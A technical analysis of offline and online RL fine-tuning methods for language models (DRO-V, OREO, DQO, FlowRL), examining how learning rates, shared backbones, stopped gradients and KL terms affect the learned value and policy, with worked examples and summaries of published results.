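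The value's share of the residual also depends on response length. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gradient of a response's log-probability can grow with length, because the log-probability is a sum over tokens. If the gradients of different tokens point in unrelated directions, $k_\pi$ grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A value that takes 90% of the residual on a 100-token answer would then take 47% on a 1,000-token answer to the same prompt.

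### Several responses to one prompt

More responses make the value less dependent on the learning rates, but the level it settles at need not be the soft value. Suppose a prompt has $n$ logged responses whose policy gradients are equally long and mutually orthogonal, so that training on one response doesn't affect the others. Suppose also that the responses are so improbable that the sum of their probabilities doesn't constrain them. Starting from $V = 0$, the linearised calculation gives

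$$V = \bar{r}\; \frac{n k_V}{n k_V + \tau^2 k_\pi},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the logged responses. With a reward of 1 for half of them, 0 for the rest, and $\tau = k_V = k_\pi = 1$, the value is 0.33 for two responses and 0.495 for a hundred. It approaches the mean reward of 0.5. If the reference policy is also correct half the time, the soft value is 0.620.

The gap remains because the policy has learned each logged response separately. It has made each logged correct answer $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times as likely, while the optimal policy would make it only 1.46 times as likely. Correct answers outside the data have not become more likely. For the value to reach 0.620, the policy has to generalise, raising the probability of unseen correct answers along with the logged ones. The total probability of correct answers then limits how far each one can rise, which forces the value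 up.

Overlap between the policy gradients of different responses can also keep the value from reaching the mean reward, even with many responses. If training on any one response raises the log-probability of all the others, the policy can absorb part of the reward they have in common, which the value would otherwise learn.

### Learning rates are not comparable across designs

Published choices of learning rate differ widely. When tuning path consistency learning, Nachum and colleagues never selected a higher rate for the value than for the policy. DRO-V uses the same rate for both by default. In the grid experiments of *Trajectory balance*, Malkin and colleagues trained the policy at 0.001 and the log normaliser, $\log Z$, at 0.1, which is 100 times higher.

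These ratios are less contradictory than they look, because the division depends on the $k$'s as well as the learning rates. In the grid experiments, $\log Z$ is a single trainable number. Adam moves a single parameter by roughly its learning rate per step, so a change of 10 units takes about 10,000 steps at 0.001 and about 100 at 0.1. A value network's output depends on many parameters that move together, so it can change as fast with a much lower learning rate. Malkin and colleagues also had little room to raise the policy's learning rate, because 0.001 was the highest power of ten that didn't make the policy collapse quickly onto a few outcomes.

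The length of training also matters. Richemond and colleagues trained their smaller model for 40,000 steps, but Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on a language model typically lasts a few hundred updates. The policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only small changes, while a newly initialised log-partition network has to learn its whole function in those few updates. They call this a learning-horizon mismatch. A learning rate that is harmless over 40,000 steps could leave the value far from its fitted level after 400.

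### A shared backbone

Two full networks are expensive, and many reinforcement-learning systems save memory by giving policy and value a common *backbone*, the layers that both use, with separate output layers on top. An update meant for one output then also moves the other. The linearised calculation needs one more quantity, the inner product of the two gradients over the shared parameters:

$$k_x = \eta\, \nabla V \cdot \nabla \log \pi.$$

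With one learning rate $\eta$ for all parameters, a step on $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$ gives

$$\Delta V = (k_V + \tau k_x)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta(\tau \log \pi) = (\tau^2 k_\pi + \tau k_x)\,\delta.$$

Both contain the term $\tau k_x$. If it is positive, the updates to the two outputs reinforce each other and the shares move closer together. If it is negative, each update partly undoes the other, and the smaller one can reverse direction. The table starts from $V = 0$ and the reference policy, with $r = 1$ and $\tau = 1$.

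| Arrangement | $k_V$ | $k_\pi$ | $k_x$ | Final $V$ | Probability of the response, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 1 | 1 | – | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Separate networks | 9 | 1 | – | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Shared backbone | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 1.24 |
| Shared backbone | 9 | 1 | −2 | 1.17 | 0.85 |

In the last row, the value's part of each step is $9 - 2 = 7$ and the policy's is $1 - 2 = -1$. The residual and the loss both fall to zero, as they should, but the value ends at $7/6 \approx 1.17$ and the response loses 15% of its probability. If no response can earn more than 1, this value is higher than any soft value could be, and the policy has become less likely to give the best possible answer.

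This failure differs from the one in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*. In that paper, the network overestimates the log-partition by more than the policy's log-probability falls short of its target, so the residual has the wrong sign and moves the policy in the wrong direction. Here the residual stays positive throughout and pushes the response in the right direction, but the value's larger update overwhelms that push in the shared layers.

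A rewarded response loses probability whenever $k_x < -\tau k_\pi$. This is equivalent to the cosine of the angle between the two gradients being below $-\tau\sqrt{k_\pi / k_V}$. When $k_V = 9k_\pi$, this threshold is $-0.33$ at $\tau = 1$ but only $-0.033$ at $\tau = 0.1$, so at low temperatures a very slight conflict between the gradients is enough.

DRO-V's factor of $1/\tau$ would remove $\tau$ from this threshold, since the policy's part becomes $\tau(k_\pi + k_x)$. But it creates another problem on a shared backbone, because the combined update is no longer the gradient of a single loss. For example, with $\tau = 0.1$, $k_V = 1$, $k_\pi = 4$ and $k_x = -1.5$, the value changes by $-0.5\,\delta$ and the policy's term by $+0.25\,\delta$, so the residual grows. Without the factor, the residual would shrink, but the response would become less likely. Separate networks avoid both outcomes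 because all their terms are positive.

All of this applies only when a prompt's data do not determine the value. If the data have coverage and the networks can represent the optimum, the correct policy and value are still the only pair with zero loss, and conflicting gradients affect only the path training takes towards them.

### Keeping the value loss out of the backbone

One way to protect the policy is to treat the backbone's features as constants in the value loss, so that this loss trains only the value's output layer and the policy loss alone changes the backbone. *ADAPT* (2026) does this for robots that navigate by sound and depth images. It trains them with PPO, an *actor-critic* method in which the value network has its own loss and learns to predict rewards. The paper's reason for stopping the value gradient is that value and policy gradients can interfere, particularly while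 the value is still adapting to the scale of the rewards.

The same arrangement is possible for the squared residual. Write $k_H$ for the output layer's contribution to $k_V$. The step becomes

$$\Delta V = (k_H + \tau k_x)\,\delta, \qquad \Delta(\tau \log \pi) = \tau^2 k_\pi\, \delta.$$

A positive residual now always makes the response more likely. Suppose the output layer contributes 3 of the 9 units of $k_V$ in the last row of the table. The value and the policy then each change by $\delta$, so the value ends at 0.5 and the response becomes 1.65 times as likely.

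The value still depends on the policy's training, because the policy loss changes the features the value is computed from. If the output layer supplied only 1 unit, the value would change by $(1 - 2)\,\delta = -\delta$ while the policy's term changed by $+\delta$. These changes would cancel, so the residual would never shrink, and the policy would keep raising the response's probability while the value kept falling. A higher learning rate for the output layer fixes this, because it increases $k_H$ without affecting the other terms.

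### Win rates with two networks and with one

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V on T5 text-to-text models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The starting models had already been trained to follow instructions and also served as the reference policies. The training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses to prompts. Another language model, PaLM2, compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and how well they fulfilled the instruction.

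With separate policy and value networks, a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for each and batches of 32, the smaller model's answers beat the starting model's in 78.9% of comparisons after up to 40,000 steps. The larger model's won 81.5% after up to 20,000 steps. DRO-V's answers also beat KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons at the smaller size and 57.5% at the larger. The researchers tried three temperatures for KTO but used $\tau = 1$ for DRO-V without a search, so extra tuning does not explain DRO-V's advantage.

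To measure the effect of sharing, they trained four versions of the smaller model for 10,000 steps each. The policy and value either shared one network or used two, and the value either was a single number for the whole batch or varied within it.

| Version | Win rate over the starting model | How often the best version beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks, varying value | 76.6% | – |
| Two networks, single value | 72.1% | 54.9% |
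| One network, single value | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| One network, varying value | 55.5% | 74.7% |

The number of networks affected performance far more than the form of the value. Going from two networks to one reduced performance by 21 percentage points with a varying value and by 14.5 with a single value. A varying value helped only with two networks. With one network, the single-value version won 54.8% of direct comparisons. This pattern would make sense if training a varying value through the policy's outputs disturbed the policy more than training a constant did, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

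The learning-rate experiments, again on the smaller model, varied either the policy and value rates together or only the value rate. The entries are win rates against the starting model.

| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Value only, policy at $10^{-4}$ | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

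Each increase in the value network's learning rate raised the win rate slightly, but a 50-fold increase raised it by only 2.3 points. The main results had standard deviations of about one point across sets of test prompts, so the last gain of 0.2 points is too small to interpret. If the two $k$'s were equal at the default learning rates, the same 50-fold increase would raise the value's share of a single response's residual from 9% to 83%. The policy's quality evidently depended on the value much less than that range suggests.

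There are several possible reasons why the learning rates made little difference. A prompt could appear with more than one response, which reduces the learning rates' influence. The researchers also normalised the rewards to an average of zero, so a value network whose outputs start near zero would begin at about the right average level and only have to learn the differences between prompts. In the 10,000-step comparison, replacing the varying value with a single number lowered the result by only 4.5 points, so a better learning rate could gain little. Finally, each reported result comes from the best of the checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, which hides some differences in training speed.

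Richemond and colleagues conclude from the weak effect of the value's learning rate that the factor of $1/\tau$ on the policy is even more important. The learning-rate sweep can't support this, because it was run at $\tau = 1$, where the factor is 1. Their temperature sweep is more relevant, with win rates of 70.5% at $\tau = 0.1$, 78.9% at $\tau = 1$ and 76.6% at $\tau = 5$. But changing the temperature also changes the optimal policy, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the factor either.

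None of the experiments measured the accuracy of the value, and the win rates can't stand in for such a measurement.

### Shared outputs and shared layers

In the one-network version, Richemond and colleagues used the policy's logits as the value's outputs. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a shared backbone with a separate output layer for the value.

If the value is the logit of one particular token, raising the value by 1 also multiplies that token's odds by $e \approx 2.7$. Yuan and colleagues' TBRM avoids this by using the log-sum-exp of all the logits as the value, and it performed well without a second network. But TBRM was trained on fresh responses, while DRO-V trains on logged ones, where errors in the value do more harm.

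Evidence from actor-critic methods supports the distinction between shared outputs and shared layers. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three designs for agents that play two-player games. The design that used the same outputs for the policy and action values won at most 3% of its games. A shared backbone with separate output layers won 53% after 200 million simulator evaluations and 89% after 800 million. Fully separate networks won 61% and 89% at the same points but needed twice as much compute, so the shared backbone was the better choice when compute was fixed.

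Sharing outputs between the policy and the value can work in a language model if the value's scale is controlled. *SAPO* (2026) reads values from the policy model's logits and trains them to predict future rewards. It reports tests on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, in which four components were removed one at a time. Removing the scaling of the value targets caused the largest overall drop in success, with models of both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *SAPO* describes this as consistent with large shifts in the value's logits disturbing the policy. With scaling, the correlation between predicted values and observed returns rose steadily during training, but correlation ignores any constant offset, so it can't show that the predicted values were at the right level.

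A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 experiment that compares shared and separate backbones for the squared residual itself. OREO, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, trains a separate value network together with the policy. FlowRL, by Zhu and colleagues, is closer to a shared design because it computes the log-partition with a small three-layer network whose input is the language model's hidden states averaged over the prompt. Liu and colleagues later changed how FlowRL obtains the log-partition, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared features from the effect of using a learned $\log Z$.

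Actor-critic experiments have given conflicting results on whether the value loss should update a network shared with the policy. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) found that a shared transformer hurt performance in simulated control tasks unless the researchers froze it during the value's updates. With the freeze, it did about as well as two separate transformers. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a language model did better when the value loss could change the backbone, with 76.4% accuracy on the MATH500 problems compared with 67.2% when it could not. The version with the stopped gradient stayed closer to the initial policy early on but levelled off sooner, and its value predictions were less accurate. The paper's explanation is that features that help to predict success also help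 to generate good answers.

These results transfer only partly to DRO-V. An actor-critic value learns from rewards alone, whereas in DRO-V's squared residual the policy can offset the value's errors. Better shared features might still help both outputs, but the loss could also fall because one output was compensating for the other, so a falling loss alone would not show that the features had helped.

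## OREO: stopped gradients and a value for every token

DRO-V's residual contains one value per prompt and treats the whole response as a single action. OREO (Offline REasoning Optimization) trains a value at every token to locate the step where a long answer went wrong. The data may leave each of these extra values undetermined too. OREO also stops some gradients, so its updates no longer descend a single loss.

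### A residual at every position

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, by Huaijie Wang, Shibo Hao and colleagues, introduces OREO. The method starts from the one-step condition of path consistency learning, without a discount. At the optimum, $\tau$ times a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in the soft value. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of a response, and $a_t$ the next token.

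In their tasks the only reward comes at the end, when a checker marks the answer. They therefore add up the condition from position $t$ to the last token, which cancels every later value. Write $\ell_t = \tau \log[\pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)]$ for one token's log-ratio in units of reward. The residual at position $t$ is then

$$\delta_t = r(x,y) - V(s_t) - \sum_{i \geq t} \ell_i,$$

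and $\delta_0$ is DRO's residual. The value loss is the average of $\delta_t^2$ over the $T$ positions, with the policy held constant. The policy loss uses the same residuals, with the value held constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \Bigl(r - V(s_t) - \ell_t - \mathrm{sg}\Bigl[\sum_{i>t} \ell_i\Bigr]\Bigr)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr).$$

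The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the later log-ratios constant, so the residual at position $t$ changes only the probability of token $t$. The researchers use it to give every step the same scale in the gradient. They added the final KL term to stabilise training.

### A three-token answer that appears once

In an invented example, the correct answer to a prompt has three tokens, and the reference policy picks the right token half the time at each position. The final reward is 1 if all three tokens are right and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 1$, the soft value is 0.195 at the prompt, 0.357 after one right token and 0.620 after two.

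Suppose the data contain only the correct response, with its reward of 1. Setting all three residuals to zero and subtracting neighbouring equations gives

$$\ell_0 = V(s_1) - V(s_0), \qquad \ell_1 = V(s_2) - V(s_1), \qquad \ell_2 = 1 - V(s_2).$$

The policy can match almost any sequence of values by setting its log-ratios to their differences. The only limit is that no probability can exceed 1, so in this example a value can rise by at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ per token. It can fall by any amount. All of these solutions have zero residuals:

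| Solution | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | Probability of each right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.195 | 0.357 | 0.620 | 0.588, 0.650, 0.731 |
| Memorised rating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 |
| True values plus 0.2 | 0.395 | 0.557 | 0.820 | 0.588, 0.650, 0.599 |
| Value falls at a right token | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.746, 0.303, 0.911 |

In the third row, all the values are too high by the same amount, and only the last token's log-ratio had to change to compensate. In the fourth, the second token is correct, but the policy has made it less likely, and the value drops by 0.5 there as if the token were an error.

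More responses help only if they branch at the right states. $V(s_2)$ becomes identifiable when the data contain both possible tokens after $s_2$, because their probabilities must sum to one. Identifying $V(s_1)$ requires both tokens after $s_1$ and enough continuations of each. OREO inherits this per-token coverage requirement from path consistency learning.

Real data are far from this. For their smaller maths model, the researchers sampled ten responses per problem. Ten long responses soon diverge, after which each prefix has only one continuation. The estimated value of such a prefix depends on how the network generalises from similar prefixes, much as a shared value network can learn from one response per prompt.

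Good demonstrations do not remove the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) trained Q-functions for a small investment problem on 2,000 transitions from the optimal policy, then compared them with the true values on all 4,795 feasible state-action pairs. Minimising the Bellman error on those transitions did not recover the true values for other state-action pairs, consistent with the results of Fujimoto and colleagues.

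### What stopping gradients changes

Two of OREO's three stopped gradients, the one on the policy in the value loss and the one on the value in the policy loss, have no effect when the two networks share no parameters. Differentiating the squared residual with respect to one network's parameters already holds the other network fixed, so the result is the ordinary joint gradient, apart from the choice of learning rates.

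With a shared backbone, this equivalence holds only if both losses send gradients into the shared layers with equal weight.

Freezing also matters when the residual contains the value of the next state. In the one-step residual $r + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - \ell_t$, freezing $V(s_{t+1})$ makes it a fixed target for $V(s_t)$, as in fitted Q-evaluation. The question of whether to freeze $V(s_{t+1})$ doesn't arise in OREO, because its sums run to the end of the response.

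A closely related method, DQO, does face it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) derive DQO from an actor-critic algorithm in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. They average targets that extend different numbers of tokens ahead, with weights set by a parameter $\lambda$. Each target ends in a frozen estimate of the value at the state it reaches. At $\lambda = 1$ the target extends to the end of the response, and DQO's losses match OREO's except for the handling of the last token, the KL term and extra weights on the responses.

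When Ji and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95 with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. At 0.95, the targets for early tokens of a long response depend almost entirely on the network's value estimates for later tokens. The drop suggests that those estimates were not accurate enough to train on.

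OREO's third freeze, on the later log-ratios, changes the policy's update even with separate networks. Leaving out the KL term and constant factors, the two versions move the policy along

$$\text{without the freeze: } \sum_i (\delta_0 + \dots + \delta_i)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad \text{with it: } \sum_i \delta_i\, \nabla \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Without the stopped gradient, each token's update sums the residuals from all positions up to and including its own. If all residuals start out equal, the update for the last token of a 1,000-token answer is 1,000 times as large as the update for the first. With the stopped gradient, the two updates are the same size.

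On fresh samples from the current policy, the frozen version's average is the gradient of the original objective $J$, and $V(s_i)$ only reduces noise. The full version multiplies the first token's share of that gradient by 1, the second's by 2, and so on, so stopping the gradient brings training closer to the objective. OREO trains on logged data, where this is not guaranteed.

Every term in both versions has a residual as a factor, so any pair with zero residuals is still a fixed point. But the frozen updates are not the gradient of any function. If they were, the effect of $\ell_2$ on the update to $\ell_0$ would equal the effect of $\ell_0$ on the update to $\ell_2$, but $\delta_0$ contains $\ell_2$ while $\delta_2$ does not contain $\ell_0$.

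The stopped gradients matter when the networks cannot bring every residual to zero. Suppose a two-token response has a reward of 1, both values are stuck at 0, and a single parameter $u$ sets both log-ratios. The residuals are $1 - 2u$ and $1 - u$. The sum of their squares is smallest at $u = 0.6$, but updates with stopped gradients settle at $u = 2/3$, where the sum is 11% higher.

The freeze also changes which zero-residual solution training reaches. The next table applies the linearised calculation from the DRO-V section to the three-token answer. It assumes that value and policy respond equally strongly to a residual, that updates at one position don't affect the others, and that training starts from zero values and the reference policy.

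| Policy update | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ | Probability of each right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later log-ratios frozen | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.567, 0.642, 0.824 |
| Full joint gradient | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.385 | 0.540, 0.630, 0.925 |

The values in the first row match the reference policy's success rates of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 only by coincidence, since the calculation never uses them. If the reference policy picked each right token a tenth of the time, the calculation would give the same three values, but the true success rates would be 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A value that rises smoothly along a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the problem.

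### How the KL term biases the value

At the optimal pair $(\pi^*, V^*)$ the residuals are zero, but the gradient of the extra KL term is not, because $\pi^*$ differs from the reference policy. The optimal pair is therefore not a stationary point of training with this term. The policy stops before it reaches $\pi^*$, and the value network fits the part of the reward that the policy does not account for.

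The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a prompt whose outcome depends on one token, with samples from the current policy. The average gradient of $\delta^2$ is then $-2\tau\,\nabla J$, and $J$ already contains $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}$. Adding $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ to the loss has the same effect on the policy as raising the penalty weight from $\tau$ to

$$\tau + \frac{\alpha}{2\tau}.$$

The published settings are $\tau = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, which give 0.197, more than six times $\tau$. The value, however, still fits the reward minus only $\tau$ times the KL divergence. It ends below the soft value, and the gap is largest for hard prompts:

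| Reference policy's success rate | $V^*$ | Fitted value with the KL term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| 10% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| 1% | 0.862 | 0.554 |

Logged data can make the bias much larger. If the responses to the 1% prompt come from the reference policy and the value network keeps up with training, the policy stops improving at a success rate of about 4%. The fitted value is then about 0.01, compared with a soft value of 0.86.

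When a response's prefixes appear only once and each has a free value, the KL term makes the minimiser unique, but that minimiser is the solution in which the policy has learned nothing. Among the solutions in the first table, only the memorised rating makes both the residuals and the KL term zero. Shared parameters and a short training run keep real models away from that point. Training made one pass through the data for the smaller maths model and two for the 7-billion-parameter one.

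### When the value and the policy disagree

A value at every token allows a check that DRO-V does not. If every residual is zero, the change in value across a reasoning step equals the sum of the policy's log-ratios over the same tokens:

$$V(s_j) - V(s_i) = \sum_{t=i}^{j-1} \ell_t.$$

The left side is the *explicit* advantage of the step, from the value network, and the right side is the *policy-implied* advantage. Their difference is $\delta_i - \delta_j$, so if they differ, at least one residual isn't zero.

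*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* uses case studies to compare the explicit advantage, computed from the value network, with the advantage implied by the policy. In a GSM8K problem, one candidate step contains the incorrect conclusion that "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80". The value network's output falls from 0.816 to 0.385 across this step, an explicit advantage of $-0.431$. The policy-implied advantage is much smaller in magnitude, although both measures rank the correct step higher. In a harder MATH problem, only the explicit advantage identifies the correct step.

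The researchers suggest that the *softmax bottleneck* may explain the gap. The policy computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from one hidden state, through a linear layer and a softmax, which limits which probability patterns it can produce. The value network takes the text including the new token as input, so it can process that token through all its layers. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The bottleneck restricts what a model can represent across many contexts, but it does not obviously prevent the model from lowering the probability of one wrong number in one context.

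Another possible explanation is the temperature. To match an explicit advantage of $-0.431$ at $\tau = 0.03$, the log-ratios would have to sum to $-14.4$ before multiplication by $\tau$, making the step about 1.7 million times less likely under the policy than under the reference policy. A short training run with an added KL penalty is unlikely to change the policy that much.

The value network's outputs, 0.82 before the wrong step and 0.38 after it, are far more plausible as success rates than as soft values. If they were soft values at $\tau = 0.03$, the reference policy would succeed about 0.2% of the time before the wrong step and about once in a billion attempts after it. That is hard to believe for GSM8K, where the researchers' starting models solve 73.5% and 82.9% of test problems. The fitted-value identity also predicts success rates while the policy is still close to the reference,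 because the fitted value is then the mean reward in the data.

On that reading, the correct change in soft value would be only

$$0.03 \times \log\frac{0.385}{0.816} \approx -0.023.$$

The policy's small advantage could then be about right, and the value network would be the one further from $V^*$. The paper gives too few numbers to settle this, but the published example is more consistent with a network that predicts success than with one that has learned the soft value.

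Ji and colleagues present a similar case for DQO. The value stays between 0.60 and 0.80 over four correct segments of a GSM8K answer, then falls to 0.10 at the first error and to 0.001 after that. One segment later it climbs back to 0.47, although the answer stays wrong to the end. The answer came from the training set, so the network had already seen its rating. These hand-picked examples show that a value network can react to an error, but they don't show how often it does.

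### Accuracy with and without per-token values

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. They compared OREO with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO and KTO. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the starting model, and rejection sampling fine-tunes on correct responses only.

| Model and test set | OREO | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | Supervised fine-tuning |
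|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 77.3% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 52.5% | 50.3% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 85.9% | 83.6% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| 7B, MATH | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 46.8% |

OREO leads the next-best method by about two points in every row. The paper gives no error bars, and sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about one point, but a lead on both datasets and both models is unlikely to be luck. On ALFWorld's household tasks, OREO succeeded in 79.1% of unseen environments, compared with 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for rejection sampling. In seen environments, its lead over rejection sampling was only 1.4 points.

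These results support OREO as a training method, but they don't show that its gains come from having a value at every token. The researchers also tested a response-level version, whose policy loss uses only the residual at the prompt and is close to DRO's. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* describes this version as worse than the token-level one. It scored 74.5% on GSM8K, the easier dataset, which is 2.8 points lower than the token-level version, but both scored 52.5% on MATH.

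A step-level version, which treats each reasoning step as one action, did about as well as the token-level one and slightly better on GSM8K. The researchers suggest that the value's limited accuracy at individual positions may add noise to the policy's training.

In theory, the policy can assign credit to individual tokens without a learned value for each. If the residual of every complete response is zero and the data have coverage, the policy is $\pi^*$, and each token's log-ratio equals the change in the true soft value. Yuan and colleagues make this argument for TBRM, which uses one residual per response and needs only the final reward.

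DQO's results are also mixed. On the Gemma model, DQO beat DRO by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. On a Qwen model trained to write much longer solutions, it led by 3.1 and 7.3 points, which suggests that a value for every token may matter more for long responses. But DQO weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy, capped at $e \approx 2.7$. Ji and colleagues added these weights because the fitted value matches the policy's own soft value only on data from that policy. Without the weights in the policy loss, the Gemma model trained with DQO scored below 59% on GSM8K, compared with 62.9% for DRO.

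Removing the weights only from the value loss lowered scores by 2.6 points on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K. When a prefix has only one logged continuation, a weight affects how fast training approaches the best-fitting value, but not what that value is. So any improvement the weights made to the values must have come from prefixes with several continuations or from similar prefixes that shared parameters.

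### What a search can test

OREO's value network can also guide a *beam search*, which builds an answer step by step. At each step, the search extends each of $B$ partial answers with $B$ possible next steps and keeps the $B$ results with the highest values. At $B = 7$, accuracy rose by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. If greedy accuracy was the 77.3% and 52.5% in the table above, beam search reached about 86% and 62%. On ALFWorld, where the search cannot look ahead, choosing the highest-valued of five sampled actions also raised the success rate.

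The search results are better evidence about the value network than the case studies, because they cover hundreds of problems instead of a few chosen examples. They show that the network ranks partial answers well enough to be useful. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* draws the stronger conclusion that the explicit value distinguishes correct steps better than the policy does. But part of beam search's gain over greedy decoding could come from having more candidates, since beam search considers up to 49 at each step and greedy decoding follows a single answer. Ranking the same candidates by the policy's log-ratios would separate the effect of the value network from the effect of having more candidates.

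A search also cannot show that the values are at the right level, because adding the same amount to every value for a prompt does not change how the candidates rank. The candidates being compared have taken the same number of steps, so an error that depends only on the prompt and the step number does not change the ranking either.

The beam search would also have worked just as well if the network had learned success rates instead of soft values. With a final reward of 0 or 1, the soft value of a prefix increases with the reference policy's success rate from that prefix, so both rank the candidates identically.

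### Later tests and criticism

A limited search found no independent replication of OREO and no measurement of its value error. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarise the claims made for the method. The first also notes that the compute OREO needs grows with response length and value-model training.

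The closest thing to a replication of DQO comes from the OREO researchers. DQO had no public code at the time, so they implemented it themselves and used it to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on their data. It scored 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, compared with OREO's 77.3% and 52.5%. DQO still beat the starting model, which supports the general approach, but the researchers may not have tuned it as carefully as their own method.

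*TPPO* (2026) argues that PPO's value networks for language models struggle to track how value changes from one token to the next. OREO trains its value network much as PPO does, by squared error against sampled returns, except that it subtracts the policy's log-ratios from the return. A network can predict well on average whether an answer will succeed and still misjudge the small changes between neighbouring tokens. OREO's case studies and beam search compare whole reasoning steps, so they don't rule out the same weakness in its token-level values.

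## FlowRL, PACED-RL and GFlowRL: is the learned log-partition informative or noise?

FlowRL and PACED-RL again use one value per prompt, and they train on freshly sampled answers. In both, a small network outputs the value as a log-partition, $\log Z = V/\tau$. Two papers from 2026 disagree about what this network learns. *Beyond Normalization*, which introduces PACED-RL, uses $\log Z$ to estimate how often the model solves a prompt. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research conclude that FlowRL's $\log Z$ is mostly noise, and their method, GFlowRL, doesn't use the network.

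### FlowRL's loss and its network

Zhu and colleagues designed FlowRL to preserve the variety of answers that pure reward maximisation tends to lose. The loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FlowRL}} = w\left(\log Z(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\hat r$ is the reward after standardisation within a group of eight answers to the same prompt, and $\tau = 1/15$. The weight $w$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. FlowRL clips this ratio to a range around 1 and passes no gradient through it. The weight corrects for using one batch of answers in several updates. Without it, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on six maths benchmarks fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

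The three-layer network for $\log Z$ starts from random weights and reads the language model's final-layer hidden states, averaged over the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe the input as the prompt's final hidden state, but the FlowRL appendix specifies the average. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether gradients from the loss also flow through these hidden states into the language model. If they do, FlowRL has a shared backbone.

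*Flow of Reasoning* (2024), an earlier method that applied GFlowNet training to multi-step reasoning, learns a single $\log Z$ for all prompts, according to Liu and colleagues. It was meant for narrow tasks with few examples, sometimes about 15, where the prompts may be similar enough for one number to fit them all. On a mixed set of prompts with unstandardised rewards, a shared number has the same bias as any constant value. *Flow of Reasoning* averaged 29.5% in Liu and colleagues' maths comparison, while Zhu and colleagues report 35.6% for FlowRL with the same base model. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the shared number.

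### What FlowRL's network has to fit

FlowRL's standardised rewards leave its network almost nothing to learn about difficulty. This follows from a short calculation that neither paper makes.

For a given policy, the best-fitting $\log Z$ is the average of $\hat r/\tau$ minus the average per-token log-ratio. Standardisation makes the average of $\hat r$ exactly zero in every group, whether one answer in the group is correct or seven are. That leaves only the log-ratio term, which is zero at the start of training and stays small while the policy is close to the reference. The best-fitting $\log Z$ is therefore close to zero for every prompt during that time.

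The true log-partition for the same loss is nowhere near zero. If all answers have length $L$, a zero residual requires $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{L(\hat r/\tau - \log Z)}$, and these probabilities sum to one only if

$$\log Z = \frac{1}{L}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{L \hat r/\tau}\right].$$

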